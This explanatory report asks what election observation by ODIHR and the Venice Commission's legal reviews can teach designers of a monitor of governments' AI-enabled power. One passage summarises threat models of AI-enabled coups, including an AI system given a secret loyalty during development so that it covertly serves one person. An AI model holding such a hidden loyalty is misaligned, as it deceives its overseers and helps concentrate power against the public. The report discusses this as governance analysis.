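# Election observation and the Venice Commission as precedents for monitoring governments' own AI-enabled power

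## What are election observation and the Venice Commission, and why compare them with a monitor of state AI power?

In election observation, outsiders watch how a country runs an election and report publicly on what they find. The best-known organiser across Europe, North America and Central Asia is the Office for Democratic Institutions and Human Rights (ODIHR), the Warsaw-based human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). The Venice Commission, a body of constitutional lawyers under the Council of Europe, reviews laws and constitutional amendments and gives a view on whether they meet European standards. Both institutions go back to 1990, when communist rule was ending in Central and Eastern Europe, and have judged governments since then.

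They share a difficulty, which is that the incumbent, the person or party in power, has some influence over the body that assesses it. The government decides whether observers may come, usually has a seat on the council that oversees them, and pays part of their costs. Kantaria (2026) points out in *Consensus or Collapse?* that when an organisation depends on states for funding, those contributions can become a tool of political pressure.

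For example, ODIHR's director reported to the Permanent Council in Vienna on 19 March 2026, and the delegations that spoke included the United States, the United Kingdom, Ukraine and Russia, according to the OSCE's *Journal of the 1558th Meeting of the Permanent Council* (2026). The council is the weekly meeting at which the OSCE's member governments run the organisation. That day it also adopted the OSCE's first annual budget since 2021. Russia had earlier blocked the budget, mainly over ODIHR's activities, according to *OSCE adopts annual budget for 2026 after five-year gridlock* (Liechtenstein, 2026).

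A body that assessed how governments use artificial intelligence to increase their own power would start from much the same position. No such body, here called an AI-power monitor, exists yet. This report is about what the people who might build one can learn from more than three decades of monitoring incumbents.

### The OSCE and ODIHR

The OSCE grew out of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, a Cold War forum for talks between East and West that produced its first major text, the Helsinki Final Act, in 1975. It took its present name in 1995. Its 57 participating States run from Canada and the United States across Europe to Central Asia and Mongolia. Euronews' *OSCE summit seeks its new presidency amid improbable unanimity* (2026) describes the OSCE as a rare forum that still includes Russia, Ukraine and Ukraine's Western allies.

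The OSCE is a security organisation, and it watches elections because governments accepted at Helsinki that respect for human rights affects peace between states as well as life inside them. It therefore treats promises about rights, elections and the rule of law as security promises, with the same standing as those about armies. ODIHR's job is to help states keep them.

ODIHR is a small office for that job. Its annual report for 2025, *Democracy and Human Rights in the OSCE* (2026), lists a staff of 139 and a core budget of about €16.2 million, of which €6.5 million goes to elections. Douglas Wake, a former first deputy director of ODIHR and so hardly a neutral judge of its value, puts the election budget at about half a euro cent a year for each resident of the region. His *OSCE Election Observation* (2026) counts some 460 missions up to mid-2025. By then, ODIHR had done election work of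 some kind in every participating State except the Holy See.

Governments lend ODIHR most of its observers and pay for them. ODIHR asks no single country for more than 15 per cent of the observers it needs. The host government must also invite each mission. All participating States promised in Copenhagen in 1990 to issue these invitations, but a host can still block a mission. In early 2025, Tajikistan invited a team and then delayed its accreditation so long that the team had to leave.

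The OSCE takes nearly all its decisions by consensus, which it defines as "the absence of any objection" from any participating State. Each of the 57 therefore has a veto, with narrow exceptions. In July 1992 the other states suspended Yugoslavia without its consent, under a procedure for "clear, gross and uncorrected" violations of commitments. A second procedure, which would let ministers send two states in a dispute to conciliation against their will, has never been used. The OSCE's Parliamentary Assembly votes by majority, but it does not govern the organisation.

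OSCE states' financial contributions are far less equal than their votes. Under the OSCE's *Scales of Contributions for 2019* (2019), the United States paid 11.5 per cent of the standard scale, Germany 9.35 per cent, Russia 6 per cent, Hungary about 0.6 per cent and Azerbaijan 0.05 per cent. At those rates, Azerbaijan would pay roughly €8,000 a year towards ODIHR's core budget, but it could block that budget just as the United States could. Small states, at least, therefore get almost all their influence over ODIHR from their votes.

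### The Council of Europe and the Venice Commission

The Council of Europe, based in Strasbourg, is separate from both the OSCE and the European Union. Ten states founded it by treaty in 1949, and it now has 46 members. The OSCE also includes the United States, Canada, the Central Asian states and Russia, which the Council expelled in 2022 after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Council members must accept the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty with its own court. Government representatives sit on the Council's Committee of Ministers, which can decide most questions by two thirds of the votes cast, provided that these are also a majority of all members, so one hostile government cannot block such a decision.

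The two organisations differ just as much in legal status. By its own account the OSCE has "no legal status under international law", although it has a headquarters, permanent staff and field offices like any other international body. This complicates routine tasks such as signing contracts and buying equipment. In 1993 Russia proposed turning what was then a conference into an organisation with legal status, but the participating States did not adopt the idea. They took up the question again in the late 1990s, and a working group set up in 2006 met two or three times a year until 2022, but the OSCE still has no such status.

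The Venice Commission, formally the European Commission for Democracy through Law, began in 1990 as a "partial agreement", an arrangement that only some Council of Europe members join. According to EU Monitor's *The Venice Commission*, one of its main tasks was to help the new democracies of Central and Eastern Europe set up their political and legal institutions. In 2002, a new statute allowed countries outside the Council of Europe to join on an equal footing. The commission now has 61 members, made up of the 46 Council of Europe states, including Azerbaijan, Hungary and Türkiye, and 15 others, including Brazil, Kazakhstan, South Korea and Tunisia. Russia was a member in 2002 but is no longer on the commission's list of members.

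Under the Council of Europe's *Revised Statute of the European Commission for Democracy through Law* (2002), each state appoints one expert and one substitute for four years. They serve as individuals and may not take instructions. During a term, a government can replace its member only if the member resigns or the Commission finds the member no longer able or qualified to serve. This protects members fairly well, but a government that dislikes how its expert behaves can wait for the term to end and appoint someone more agreeable.

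Member states fund the Commission, and the Committee of Ministers adopts its budget, so here too the governments being assessed sit on the supervising body. But the Commission depends less on their cooperation than election observers do. It mainly writes opinions, which assess a law or constitutional change and recommend improvements. The government concerned can request one, but so can the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, its Secretary General or the Committee of Ministers, without that government's agreement. If one state asks about another state's law and the two disagree over the request, the matter goes to the Committee of Ministers. A government can keep observers out of its polling stations, but it can hardly stop foreign lawyers from reading a law it has published, even if it refuses to meet them or explain itself.

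### Promises, treaties and the limits of a monitor's job

This report relies on two distinctions. The first is between treaty obligations and political commitments. A state that ratifies a treaty takes on a duty under international law, and a court with jurisdiction can rule that the state has broken it. If a Council of Europe member shuts down a newspaper, for example, the publisher can go through the national courts and then take the case to the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind the state. A political commitment is a promise between governments that no court can enforce. The Copenhagen promise to invite observers is a political commitment, and so are the standards for democratic elections that go with it. If a government breaks them, other governments can complain, publicise the breach or make relations colder.

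The OSCE maintains that its commitments are no weaker for being political rather than legal, because leaders signed them at the highest level and their authority is "arguably as strong as any legal statute". The OSCE has an obvious interest in this view, since nearly all its rules are political. The claim is plausible for governments that care about being criticised for breaking a commitment, but much weaker for those that have stopped caring. Political commitments are probably easier to obtain, however, since no parliament has to ratify them and no judge will later hold a government to the exact wording. The states that accepted the Copenhagen text in 1990 might well have refused a treaty with the same contents.

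The Venice Commission falls between the two. It often assesses a law against treaties that bind the state, especially the European Convention on Human Rights, but its own opinions are advice that a parliament may lawfully ignore.

The second distinction is between observing, advising and enforcing. Observers watch and report, but they do not step in when they see fraud, and their recommendations come after the election. According to the OSCE's *Methodology*, a typical ODIHR mission has a core team of about 12 experts, several dozen observers who follow the campaign over a longer period and several hundred who come for the voting. The OSCE insists that the purpose of a mission is to help states improve, not to praise or condemn them. But Wake notes that news media and senior foreign-policy officials regularly rely on ODIHR's findings to judge how well or badly a state ran its election. An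 incumbent with something to hide has more reason to fear those judgments than the OSCE's advice.

Advising means telling a government or parliament how a legal text falls short and how to fix it. This is most of what the Venice Commission does, and ODIHR does a lot of it too, with 39 legal reviews published in 2025. One concerned a law on public gatherings that Cyprus had adopted in July of that year. The chair of the parliament's human rights committee asked ODIHR for an urgent opinion. The opinion drew wide press attention, and parliament received amendments that would lift a ban on face coverings at peaceful assemblies and allow the police to disperse a crowd only as a last resort. This is ODIHR's own account of its success, and the amendments were still awaiting adoption when the account was published. Still, the case suggests that such advice has an effect through people inside the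 country who wanted the argument.

Both bodies issue findings but have no power to enforce them. ODIHR cannot annul an election result, and the Venice Commission cannot strike down a law. Courts, voters, other governments and lenders can penalize an incumbent, and they may choose to act on the findings.

### AI-enabled concentration of power

Here, AI-enabled power means a government, or a small group within it, using AI to gain power unchecked by elections, courts, legislatures or the need for human cooperation. The last of these checks is the least familiar. Rulers have always depended on other people to drive tanks, read intercepted letters and sign arrest warrants, and any of those people can stall, leak or refuse. Tom Davidson, who wrote the report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could end this dependence.

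*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025) discusses three ways such a coup might happen. Plotters could use AI to subvert an existing army. A private group could build its own AI-controlled armed forces. Or elected leaders could use AI to dismantle the checks and balances on their power, which Davidson calls autocratisation. Autocratisation is the closest to what ODIHR and the Venice Commission already deal with, because it begins with a lawful government and may proceed through laws that each look ordinary. A private army is outside the remit of a body that monitors states, at least until its owners take over a state.

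Suppose an interior ministry wants to know which teachers, journalists and local councillors are organising against the government. Human analysts can watch only some of them, but a language model can search everything the ministry is able to intercept and produce a ranked list by morning. Or suppose ministers order thousands of opposition voters removed from the electoral register, and the officials who keep it think the order is unlawful. If software removes the names, no official is there to object or to testify afterwards. Similarly, a unit of armed drones could fire on a crowd when conscripts might have refused.

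Davidson adds that somebody with access to an AI system during its development could give it a secret loyalty, so that it serves one person's interests while appearing to serve its official purpose. An outside expert might then read all of a ministry's rules on AI use and find nothing wrong with them.

How much weight these scenarios deserve is open to dispute. An AI-enabled coup is a forecast based on what AI systems may be able to do, whereas election observers can describe ballot stuffing they have seen. Mass surveillance and automated administration require much less conjecture, though, and a monitor that waited for proof of the worst case would start work after the courts and legislatures it hoped to protect had lost their power. ODIHR has begun work on related issues. In 2025 it developed guidance on freedom of thought and AI, which covers manipulation by AI systems, and strengthened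 its methods for observing online campaigns. Neither gives it a mandate to examine how a government's own AI systems serve the people who control them.

A monitor of state AI power would often have to judge a government's conduct, such as whether the police use a surveillance system against criminals or the opposition, or whether a new law on automated decisions lets courts review those decisions. ODIHR's election observers and the Venice Commission's constitutional lawyers have made such judgements about sitting governments since the 1990s, and those governments have had time to try a wide range of countermeasures. Nuclear inspectors judge conduct less often, because they mostly check physical material against what a state has declared. They may be the better precedent for counting chips or data centres.

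One gap in the precedent is membership. China, which has the strongest AI industry outside the United States, belongs to neither the OSCE nor the Venice Commission. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, was the largest contributor on the OSCE's 2019 scale, but in 2025 it threatened to leave and criticised the organisation's election monitoring, as The Star's *OSCE nations agree on first budget in five years* (2026) reports. In January 2026 President Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international organisations, including the Venice Commission, according to Agence Europe's *Marta Cartabia regrets withdrawal of United States*. At the start of December the Commission's website still listed an American member, next to a notice of the announced withdrawal.

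## Why did governments agree to invite observers?

The promise to invite observers is one short paragraph in a long text that thirty-five governments adopted in Copenhagen on 29 June 1990. They were meeting as the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), the forerunner of the OSCE. The agenda dated from the Cold War, when such meetings mostly reviewed whether governments were keeping their promises, and it was out of date by the time the meeting took place. According to the OSCE, delegates moved the real negotiations into four informal working groups and worked through 79 proposals in three and a half weeks. Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria held their first free elections in decades during the talks. Wake notes that no CSCE document before that year had contained the word "elections" or "democracy".

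Several of the governments that have since given observers the most trouble did not negotiate the commitment to invite them. Azerbaijan, Belarus and the Central Asian states were still Soviet republics at the time. They joined the CSCE in 1992 and accepted its existing commitments, including this one, as a condition of entry.

### What paragraph 8 commits states to

In paragraph 8 of the CSCE's *Document of the Copenhagen Meeting of the Conference on the Human Dimension* (1990), the participating governments share the belief that observers, "both foreign and domestic, can enhance the electoral process". They "therefore invite" observers from any other participating State, along with "any appropriate private institutions and organizations" that wish to come. The word "any" gives the host no right to pick friendly nationalities. However, the document does not define "appropriate", so a host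 that dislikes an organisation can call it inappropriate.

Ghebali points out in *Debating Election and Election Monitoring Standards at the OSCE* that states at first promised to admit only observers from each other and from interested non-governmental organisations. The promise did not mention ODIHR because ODIHR did not exist yet.

The invitation holds "to the extent permitted by law", which in practice means the host's own law. Some states needed this clause. Frank Evers (2010), in an essay for the *OSCE Yearbook 2009*, records that even a number of Western governments had to pass legislation before international observers could work in their countries. But the clause also lets an incumbent with a loyal parliament narrow the invitation by passing a law. The best counterargument is paragraph 4 of the same document, in which states undertake to bring their laws into line with their CSCE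 commitments. A government that cites its own new law against observers has therefore broken this undertaking too. But like any political commitment, paragraph 4 has only as much force as other governments choose to give it.

For elections below the national level, states promise only to "endeavour to facilitate similar access", so a government can keep this promise even if its efforts fail. Some governments do more. In the Norwegian government's *Invitation to observe the Municipal and Governmental Elections in Norway* (2023), a diplomat told the Permanent Council that Norway had invited ODIHR and the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly to its local elections that September, in accordance with the Copenhagen commitments.

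Paragraph 8 ends by requiring observers to "undertake not to interfere in the electoral proceedings", but it does not require the host to leave observers alone. ODIHR already withholds its advice and conclusions until voting is over, under rules set out in *Common Responsibility*, its 2006 report to OSCE ministers. According to Evers, Russia wanted to go further and proposed that observers make no statements before the official results. That would have prevented them from commenting on a disputed count in the hours when their verdict matters most.

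Paragraph 8 also sets no deadline for the invitation and no minimum number of observers, and it gives observers no explicit right to enter the places where officials add up the results. ODIHR's *Election Observation Handbook* (2005) asks for an official invitation, preferably three months before election day, but this timing is not binding.

### A standing invitation, or a new one each time?

"Invite" is in the present tense, so one reading is that the governments were already inviting observers to every later election. ODIHR read it this way in a 2005 publication, quoted by Evers, which called Copenhagen "a standing invitation for OSCE states to observe each other's electoral proceedings". The grammar gives this reading some support, because the paragraph that contains "invite" uses "will" for its promises about local elections and observers' conduct.

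On the other reading, states took on a duty to invite observers to every national election. Christian Strohal, who directed ODIHR until 2008, takes this view in *Democratic Elections and their Monitoring*, and writes that ODIHR, once invited, decides whether to come and in what format. The US Helsinki Commission, a federal body that follows the OSCE, likewise wrote in 2004 that the commitments require states, including the United States, to invite observers.

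Practice mostly follows the second reading, with traces of the first. Before Denmark's 2019 election, ODIHR sent a needs assessment mission, a short visit to decide whether and how to observe, "in anticipation of an official invitation", according to its *Elections in Denmark*. It evidently regarded Danish consent as a formality. But when Belarus sent no timely invitation in 2020, ODIHR announced that it could not observe the presidential election. Three leaders of the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly (2020) could only protest that Belarus had a duty under the Copenhagen Document to facilitate observation. ODIHR and the assembly again could not observe when Russia declined to invite observers to its 2026 parliamentary election. They again called this a breach of the 1990 commitments, in the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Russian Federation continues to violate international commitments in a worrying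 pattern* (2026).

A government that sends no invitation therefore breaks its commitment, but it still keeps observers out, because only the host can give them visas and accreditation.

### From Copenhagen to Istanbul

In November 1990 the leaders of the CSCE states met in Paris, adopted the Charter of Paris for a New Europe and set up an Office for Free Elections in Warsaw. Its role was "fairly limited", according to ODIHR's *Our mandate on elections*. The office compiled information, including reports from observation missions run by others, put governments in touch with each other and held seminars. It soon began small-scale observation of its own. Ministers widened its role and renamed it ODIHR in 1992, and in Rome the following year they agreed it should carry out "comprehensive election monitoring".

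The Budapest summit of 1994 did more to shape what observers do today. Leaders there gave ODIHR an enhanced role "before, during and after elections". This longer role matters because an incumbent who has kept the main rival off the ballot months earlier may not need to tamper with the ballot boxes, and observers who came only for polling day would see an orderly vote. The leaders also asked ODIHR to assess whether the media could work freely and to write a handbook for election monitors. Evers stresses that the states left the observation method to ODIHR rather than setting it themselves. They placed remarkable trust in a small office, and they probably would not have agreed to do so ten years later, when Russia and several of its neighbours were attacking the method.

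The states closed the gap that Ghebali identified in Istanbul in 1999. Under paragraph 25 of the Charter for European Security, as reproduced in the OSCE's compilation of election commitments, they "will invite observers" from other participating States, ODIHR, the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly and other appropriate organisations. The future tense suggests that there was no standing invitation already. ODIHR traces its mandate to paragraph 8 of the 1990 Copenhagen Document, but the Istanbul commitment is a stronger basis for its own right to be invited.

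The same paragraph contains a second promise, to "follow up promptly" ODIHR's assessment and recommendations. Evers shows that ministers soon weakened it. In 2002 they called on states to "strengthen their response" to the recommendations, and in 2003 only to "further enhance their co-operation" with ODIHR.

Later attempts to add to the commitments failed. Strohal writes that ODIHR drafted additions on transparency, accountability and public confidence, known as "Copenhagen Plus", but that governments had still not acted on them by 2009. According to Ghebali, Russia had wanted to rewrite the election standards more thoroughly, and the United States and the European Union led the opposition. The need for consensus made the promise to invite observers very hard to strengthen after 1999, and also very hard to repeal.

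### Why would a cheating government invite observers?

A government that planned to hold honest elections had an obvious reason to sign in 1990, but it is harder to explain why a government that means to cheat would invite people who may catch it. The political scientist Susan Hyde set out the best-known answer in *The Pseudo-Democrat's Dilemma* (2011). Hyde uses "pseudo-democrat" to mean a leader who holds elections and claims to be a democrat but is not willing to lose.

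In Hyde's account, honest governments invited observers first, to show that their elections would be clean. Any government can claim this, so the claim alone is not evidence. Inviting foreign observers is more convincing because it carries very little risk for an honest government and is much riskier for one that plans to cheat. Costa Rica was an early example, receiving observers from the Organization of American States in 1962. As the Cold War ended, Western governments and lenders made more of their aid, recognition and memberships depend on democracy, and they treated the presence of observers as one sign of it. More honest governments then invited observers, and once most clean elections had them, an election without them looked suspicious. Many governments that planned to cheat therefore invited observers too, risking condemnation to avoid almost certain suspicion.

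On this account, the practice of inviting observers spread because governments wanted the rewards, and nobody had to campaign for it. Its original purpose was to distinguish honest governments from cheats, but it stopped doing so once everyone sent invitations. People now rely on the observers' verdict to tell them apart, which is one reason incumbents put so much effort into influencing that verdict.

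Hyde's evidence includes data on elections worldwide from 1960 to 2006, when observation went from rare to routine outside the established democracies. The book also has case studies of countries, including Haiti, Peru, Togo and Zimbabwe, where foreign benefits depended on how democratic the government appeared.

Ghebali reports that ODIHR found the parliamentary elections in Belarus in October 2004 and Uzbekistan in December 2004 fell well short of OSCE standards. Both governments nevertheless invited it back a few years later. Strohal lists them among 12 countries that invited ODIHR around the time of Russia's 2007 and 2008 elections, when Russia would not accept a mission on ODIHR's usual terms. Belarus and Uzbekistan knew by then what sort of verdict to expect. The invitations alone don't show whether they thought refusing would be worse, as Hyde's theory implies, or whether the earlier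 condemnation had not hurt them much.

### Norms, aid and membership

Judith Kelley, another political scientist, gives ideas a larger role. *Assessing the Complex Evolution of Norms* (2008) argues that beliefs about human rights and democratic elections had developed over decades and weakened the older view that elections were a purely domestic matter. The end of the Cold War then shifted power towards the states that held these beliefs. Kelley also accepts much of the signalling explanation, including that governments that cheated came under pressure to invite observers once honest governments were doing so. The disagreement is over whether that pressure could have built up if governments had not already accepted that outsiders had a legitimate interest in elections.

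*Observing Elections in "Long-Standing Democracies"* (Eschenbächer and Knoll, 2011) gives the central role to ODIHR, describing it as a "norm entrepreneur", meaning someone who promotes a rule until others adopt it as their own. Knoll had advised ODIHR's director, so this is partly an insider's view of the office's importance. ODIHR did not yet exist in June 1990, so it cannot explain why states made their promise then, though it may help explain why they kept it.

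The best evidence that norms led governments to invite observers comes from countries that had almost nothing to gain by signalling that their elections were clean. Eschenbächer and Knoll report that by August 2010 ODIHR had carried out some form of election assessment in 52 of the OSCE's 56 participating States at the time. Austria received its first mission that spring, for its presidential election, and a columnist in its most widely read newspaper asked whether the OSCE took the country for a banana republic. Austria did not need the observers' approval to get loans. It more likely accepted the mission because it had promised to, and because refusing would have given less democratic governments an excuse to do the same.

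A third explanation is that governments wanted money and membership in international organisations. On 29 May 1990, a week before the Copenhagen meeting opened, governments signed the agreement founding the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, which was to lend to countries committed to multiparty democracy. States that joined the CSCE in 1992 had to accept the election commitments to become members. The European Union made stable democratic institutions a condition of membership in 1993. This came three years after the Copenhagen promise, so it can't explain why governments made it, but it gave governments from Estonia to Bulgaria a strong reason to keep it. It explains much less about why Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan invited ODIHR, since they had no prospect of joining the EU.

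These accounts are fairly compatible. Aid and membership are among the benefits in Hyde's theory, and a shared norm makes failing to invite observers look bad. The accounts differ most over what should happen when the rewards and penalties shrink. Only governments that invite observers out of conviction will then keep doing so.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a government has already decided to cheat. If it invites observers, they will condemn the election with probability *p* and approve it otherwise. Approval brings a gain *B*, such as a loan or a summit invitation, and condemnation has a cost *C*. Refusing observers brings a penalty *N*. The government does better by inviting them if

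(1 − *p*)*B* − *pC* > −*N*

Suppose *B* = 10, *C* = 8, *N* = 4 and *p* = 0.6 (these numbers are invented, not Hyde's). Inviting observers is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 8 = −0.8, and refusing is worth −4. The government expects to lose by inviting observers but to lose more by refusing, so it invites them.

Suppose the outside world loses interest, so that *B* falls to 2 and *N* to 0.5. Inviting observers is then worth 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 8 = −4.0, and refusing them is worth −0.5. The government therefore keeps them out, even though it is no more dishonest than before and the observers are no stricter.

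The fall in the penalty for refusing observers would have been enough by itself to make the government refuse. With *B* still at 10 and *N* at 0.5, inviting them yields −0.8 and refusing yields −0.5. If only *B* falls, to 2, both choices yield −4. The highest chance of condemnation a cheating government will accept is (*B* + *N*)/(*B* + *C*). This is about 78 per cent when *B* is 10 and *N* is 4, and 25 per cent when *B* is 2 and *N* is 0.5.

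When the penalties for refusing observers fade, the governments that cheat most should stop inviting them first, because they are the most likely to be condemned. An honest government with a 5 per cent chance of condemnation would still invite observers in the second case, because the invitation is worth 1.5 to it. Observers would then see fewer of the elections that most need watching. Their average verdict could improve even while elections across the region got worse, so a monitor's published findings would not reliably show the trend unless it also counted refusals.

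The calculation takes the amount of cheating as fixed, but a government can lower *p* by cheating less, or by cheating where observers are unlikely to look. It can also invite observers late, or bring in friendlier ones to soften the condemnation. A government that cheats but still wants the benefits of approval has good reason to try these tactics before refusing observers outright.

*N* also differs from country to country, because it depends on whether anyone can withhold something the government wants. It is large for a state hoping to join the EU, but small for Russia, which is already under heavy Western sanctions, and for the United States, which refused observers in 2026 and does not need foreign lenders to approve of its elections. Sanctions cannot fully explain Russia's case, though, because its first serious clash with ODIHR over access came in 2007, when it still belonged to the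 G8 and had much more to lose.

Most governments have not followed them. Wake said in May 2026 that almost all participating States almost always welcome ODIHR to almost all their national elections. This may mean that refusing still brings penalties for most of them, or that inviting observers has become a habit that can outlast the penalties. The two possibilities will be hard to tell apart until more governments that cheat can refuse observers with little penalty.

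## How does an ODIHR mission reach its findings, and why are they believed?

Armenia's parliamentary election of 7 June 2026 illustrates what happens once a government lets observers in. The president set the date on 6 February. Three days later, two ODIHR election advisers and an OSCE Parliamentary Assembly official began a needs assessment in Yerevan, although the official invitation had not yet arrived, according to ODIHR (2026). They spent four days asking officials, parties, journalists and civil society groups what worried them about the election and whether observers would help. Everyone they met wanted a large presence, so they recommended a full mission with 24 long-term and 250 short-term observers.

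They could have recommended something smaller. The 2010 edition of ODIHR's handbook describes three other formats:

- A limited mission has experts and long-term observers but nobody to watch polling stations systematically on election day.
- An assessment mission is a team of about a dozen experts who come for roughly two weeks and look at particular issues, such as campaign finance. They reach no overall conclusion and publish nothing until the final report. ODIHR sent one to Slovenia in 2026, as ODIHR's *Slovenia parliamentary elections 2026* records.
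- An expert team stays for a few days around the vote and usually makes no public report.

ODIHR chooses between these formats by asking what observers would add. The smaller formats suit elections that people trust, where there is little to find at the polling stations, and elections that offer no real choice, where watching people vote would be pointless. A small mission is therefore not a sign of approval. The handbook even allows ODIHR to send nobody to a country that has ignored its earlier recommendations, since the new ones would be much the same. This saves money, but it also means a government can end up with less scrutiny by ignoring advice.

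### The mission to Armenia

The core team of 13 experts, later 15, arrived in Yerevan on 22 April. Thirty long-term observers deployed to the regions from 1 May, in pairs of different nationalities. On 22 May the mission published ODIHR's *Interim Report* (2026). Interim reports are partly meant to give the authorities a chance to fix problems before the vote. According to the schedule in ODIHR's *Armenia, Parliamentary Elections, 7 June 2026*, the short-term observers arrived on 3 June, attended briefings and left for the regions two days later.

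On election day there were 457 observers from 42 countries. ODIHR deployed 322 of them, and the others came in delegations from the European Parliament and the parliamentary assemblies of the OSCE and the Council of Europe. They presented their joint findings the next day in ODIHR's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026). The table lists the main questions a full mission asks and some of the answers in Armenia.

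| Part of the election | What observers want to know | Findings in Armenia |
|---|---|---|
| Legal framework | Do the laws meet OSCE commitments, and did parliament change them late? | A sound basis, but parliament rushed some 2026 amendments and passed a few after the election had been called |
| Election administration | Are the commissions competent, open and impartial? | Parties and others trusted their technical work, but some sessions had little real discussion |
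| Voter registration | Is the register accurate, and does it include everyone entitled to vote? | About 2.5 million voters, but some 6,000 displaced people were still waiting for a decision on citizenship |
| Candidate registration | Can people stand on reasonable terms? | 18 parties and alliances ran, but the law does not allow individual candidates |
| Campaign and funding | Can rivals campaign freely, and does the state stay neutral? | Credible reports of pressure to attend ruling-party events, and open Russian pressure in favour of the opposition |
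| Media | Do voters get balanced information? | Public television gave everyone equal free airtime but favoured the ruling party in its coverage |
| Complaints | Can people get a fair decision in time? | The central commission rejected all five complaints it ruled on, and the law lets too few people complain |
| Voting | Do officials follow procedure and protect secrecy? | Positive in 98 per cent of 1,653 observations |
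| Counting | Do officials count honestly and in the open? | Positive at 144 of 158 polling stations |
| Tabulation | Do officials add up the polling-station results correctly? | Positive in 43 of 50 observations |

Members of an ODIHR mission gather evidence in different ways. A legal analyst reads the election law and follows court cases. In Armenia, the media team watched eight television channels from six in the evening until midnight, measuring how much time each party received and whether the tone was positive, negative or neutral. Long-term observers sent in weekly reports on what candidates, officials and activists in the regions told them.

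Some findings therefore rest on stronger evidence than others. Observers watched the voting in polling stations, but they learned about pressure on voters to attend rallies partly from allegations, and had to decide which ones to believe. ODIHR tells its observers to record what they saw separately from what other people told them. This helps, but readers of the published statement still have to trust ODIHR's judgement when it calls an allegation credible.

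### Why ODIHR avoids "free and fair"

Observers compare what they see with standards the country has accepted. At the press conference on 8 June, Farah Karimi, who led the OSCE's short-term observers, did not call Armenia's election free and fair because, she said, only Armenians could say that (Interfax, *Election in Armenia was organized well; irregularities recorded, many ODIHR proposals unimplemented*, 2026). Albanian Times' *ODIHR Preliminary Report* quotes Lamberto Zannier, who headed ODIHR's 2025 mission to Albania, as likewise saying that it does not give a "black-and-white judgment".

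In Istanbul in 1999, OSCE leaders themselves promised to hold "free and fair elections". But using the phrase as a verdict reduces a process with many parts to a yes or no. Armenian voters had a genuine choice, but the public broadcaster favoured the ruling party. Either answer would obscure one of these facts without showing the government what to change. Measuring an election against commitments the government has signed also makes it harder for the government to dismiss the standard as foreign opinion.

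The drawback is that ODIHR leaves others to supply the short verdict most people want. Two days after the press conference, Armenia's deputy foreign minister met ODIHR's director, Maria Telalian. According to *Armenia seeks deeper cooperation with ODIHR* (2026), the two sides emphasised that the election had been free, fair and transparent.

### What can a percentage of polling stations show?

The figures for election day come mainly from short-term observers, who work in pairs. Each pair visits about ten polling stations and stays at each for 30 to 60 minutes. The two must agree on a single form for each station, in which they rate the voting as very good, good, bad or very bad. A statistician then looks for contradictions, such as a good rating from a pair who reported ballot-box stuffing.

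Suppose observers rate the voting negatively at 8 per cent of 1,500 polling stations. If they had picked those stations at random from a very large number, the usual 95 per cent margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92 / 1,500) ≈ 0.014

The margin of error is 1.4 percentage points either way, so the true share would probably lie between 6.6 and 9.4 per cent. In Armenia, which has only about 2,000 polling stations, the margin would be about 0.7 points, because the observers would have visited three quarters of them.

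According to the handbook, the core team and long-term observers plan the deployment to balance regions, towns and countryside, and each pair of observers then decides which stations in its area to visit. This gives broad coverage but not a random sample, although the handbook describes observers as "deployed randomly across the country" and treats their findings as representative. Some pairs may keep to stations near the main road, while others may go where they have heard of trouble. These habits would bias the result in opposite directions, and readers can't tell from the national total which had the larger effect.

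The error could be much larger than 1.4 points. If badly run stations were half as likely to receive a visit as well-run ones, and 8 per cent of the visited stations were badly run, the share among all stations would be almost 15 per cent. Visiting more stations in the same way would not correct this. Ratings by the same pair of observers also tend to be similar, since some people are stricter than others. With ten visits per pair and a correlation of 0.1 between their ratings (an invented figure), the margin would grow from 1.4 to about 1.9 points even if the stations were chosen at random.

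Armenian citizen observers did use a random sample. The Akanates mission placed 520 people at 260 polling stations for the whole day, according to EPDE's *Reference Note on the Voting Day Processes of the 7 June 2026*. With so few stations, a result of 8 per cent would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, but because the sample was random, that margin would be a fair guide to the sampling error. These observers could also see what happened when no foreign observers were present.

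Even a perfect sample of polling stations would provide little information about how many votes were false, because a station can get a bad rating for a stuffed ballot box or for an overcrowded room. In Armenia, ODIHR attributed the negative ratings mainly to overcrowding, poor layout and interference by party representatives, not to fraud.

ODIHR's figures are weakest for counting and tabulation, when, according to its own handbook, people are more likely to cheat than during voting. Each pair of observers normally watches only one count. In Armenia, observers made 1,653 visits during voting but saw only 158 counts, of which 14, or 9 per cent, did not get a positive rating. Even if those counts had been a random sample, the margin of error would be more than 4 percentage points. At 11 of the 38 territorial commissions that add up the results, officials kept observers away from the data entry.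 The central commission had told the officials orally to do this, citing cyber security.

A form about procedure also cannot record most of what frightens voters before they reach the polling station. After Georgia's parliamentary election of October 2024, ODIHR concluded that election day was well administered overall but that voter intimidation was widespread, as InterPressNews' *OSCE/ODIHR* reported. Many voters felt that people linked to the ruling party were watching them.

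### Why people believe the findings

ODIHR publishes its method in a handbook, which first came out in 1996. The 2010 edition includes sample forms, so a government or a journalist can check whether a mission followed its own rules. ODIHR calls the method "verifiable", which is only partly true. Outsiders can verify the procedure, but they can't check the rating of a particular polling station from the mission's statement, because it gives totals rather than the completed forms.

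The criteria are also the same for every participating State, which makes it harder for a criticised government to say that ODIHR invented a standard for it. In April 2026, for example, observers found that Hungary's election laws fell short of OSCE commitments and that disputes were not handled impartially, according to the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Hungary's parliamentary elections* (2026). Using the same criteria does not guarantee that ODIHR examines every State equally closely.

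Control over the mission probably matters more than either of these. ODIHR insists on deciding how many observers it needs and where they go, and on travelling without giving notice. It keeps deployment plans secret until election day, because polling staff who expect observers can prepare for them. If a host will not accept these conditions, ODIHR may refuse to come. Under the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Election Observation Guidelines* (2019), the assembly then stays away too, so a government cannot exclude ODIHR's experts and invite only parliamentarians. The host still has some control through accreditation. Armenia's central election commission, for example, refused to accredit one prospective member of the 2026 observation mission.

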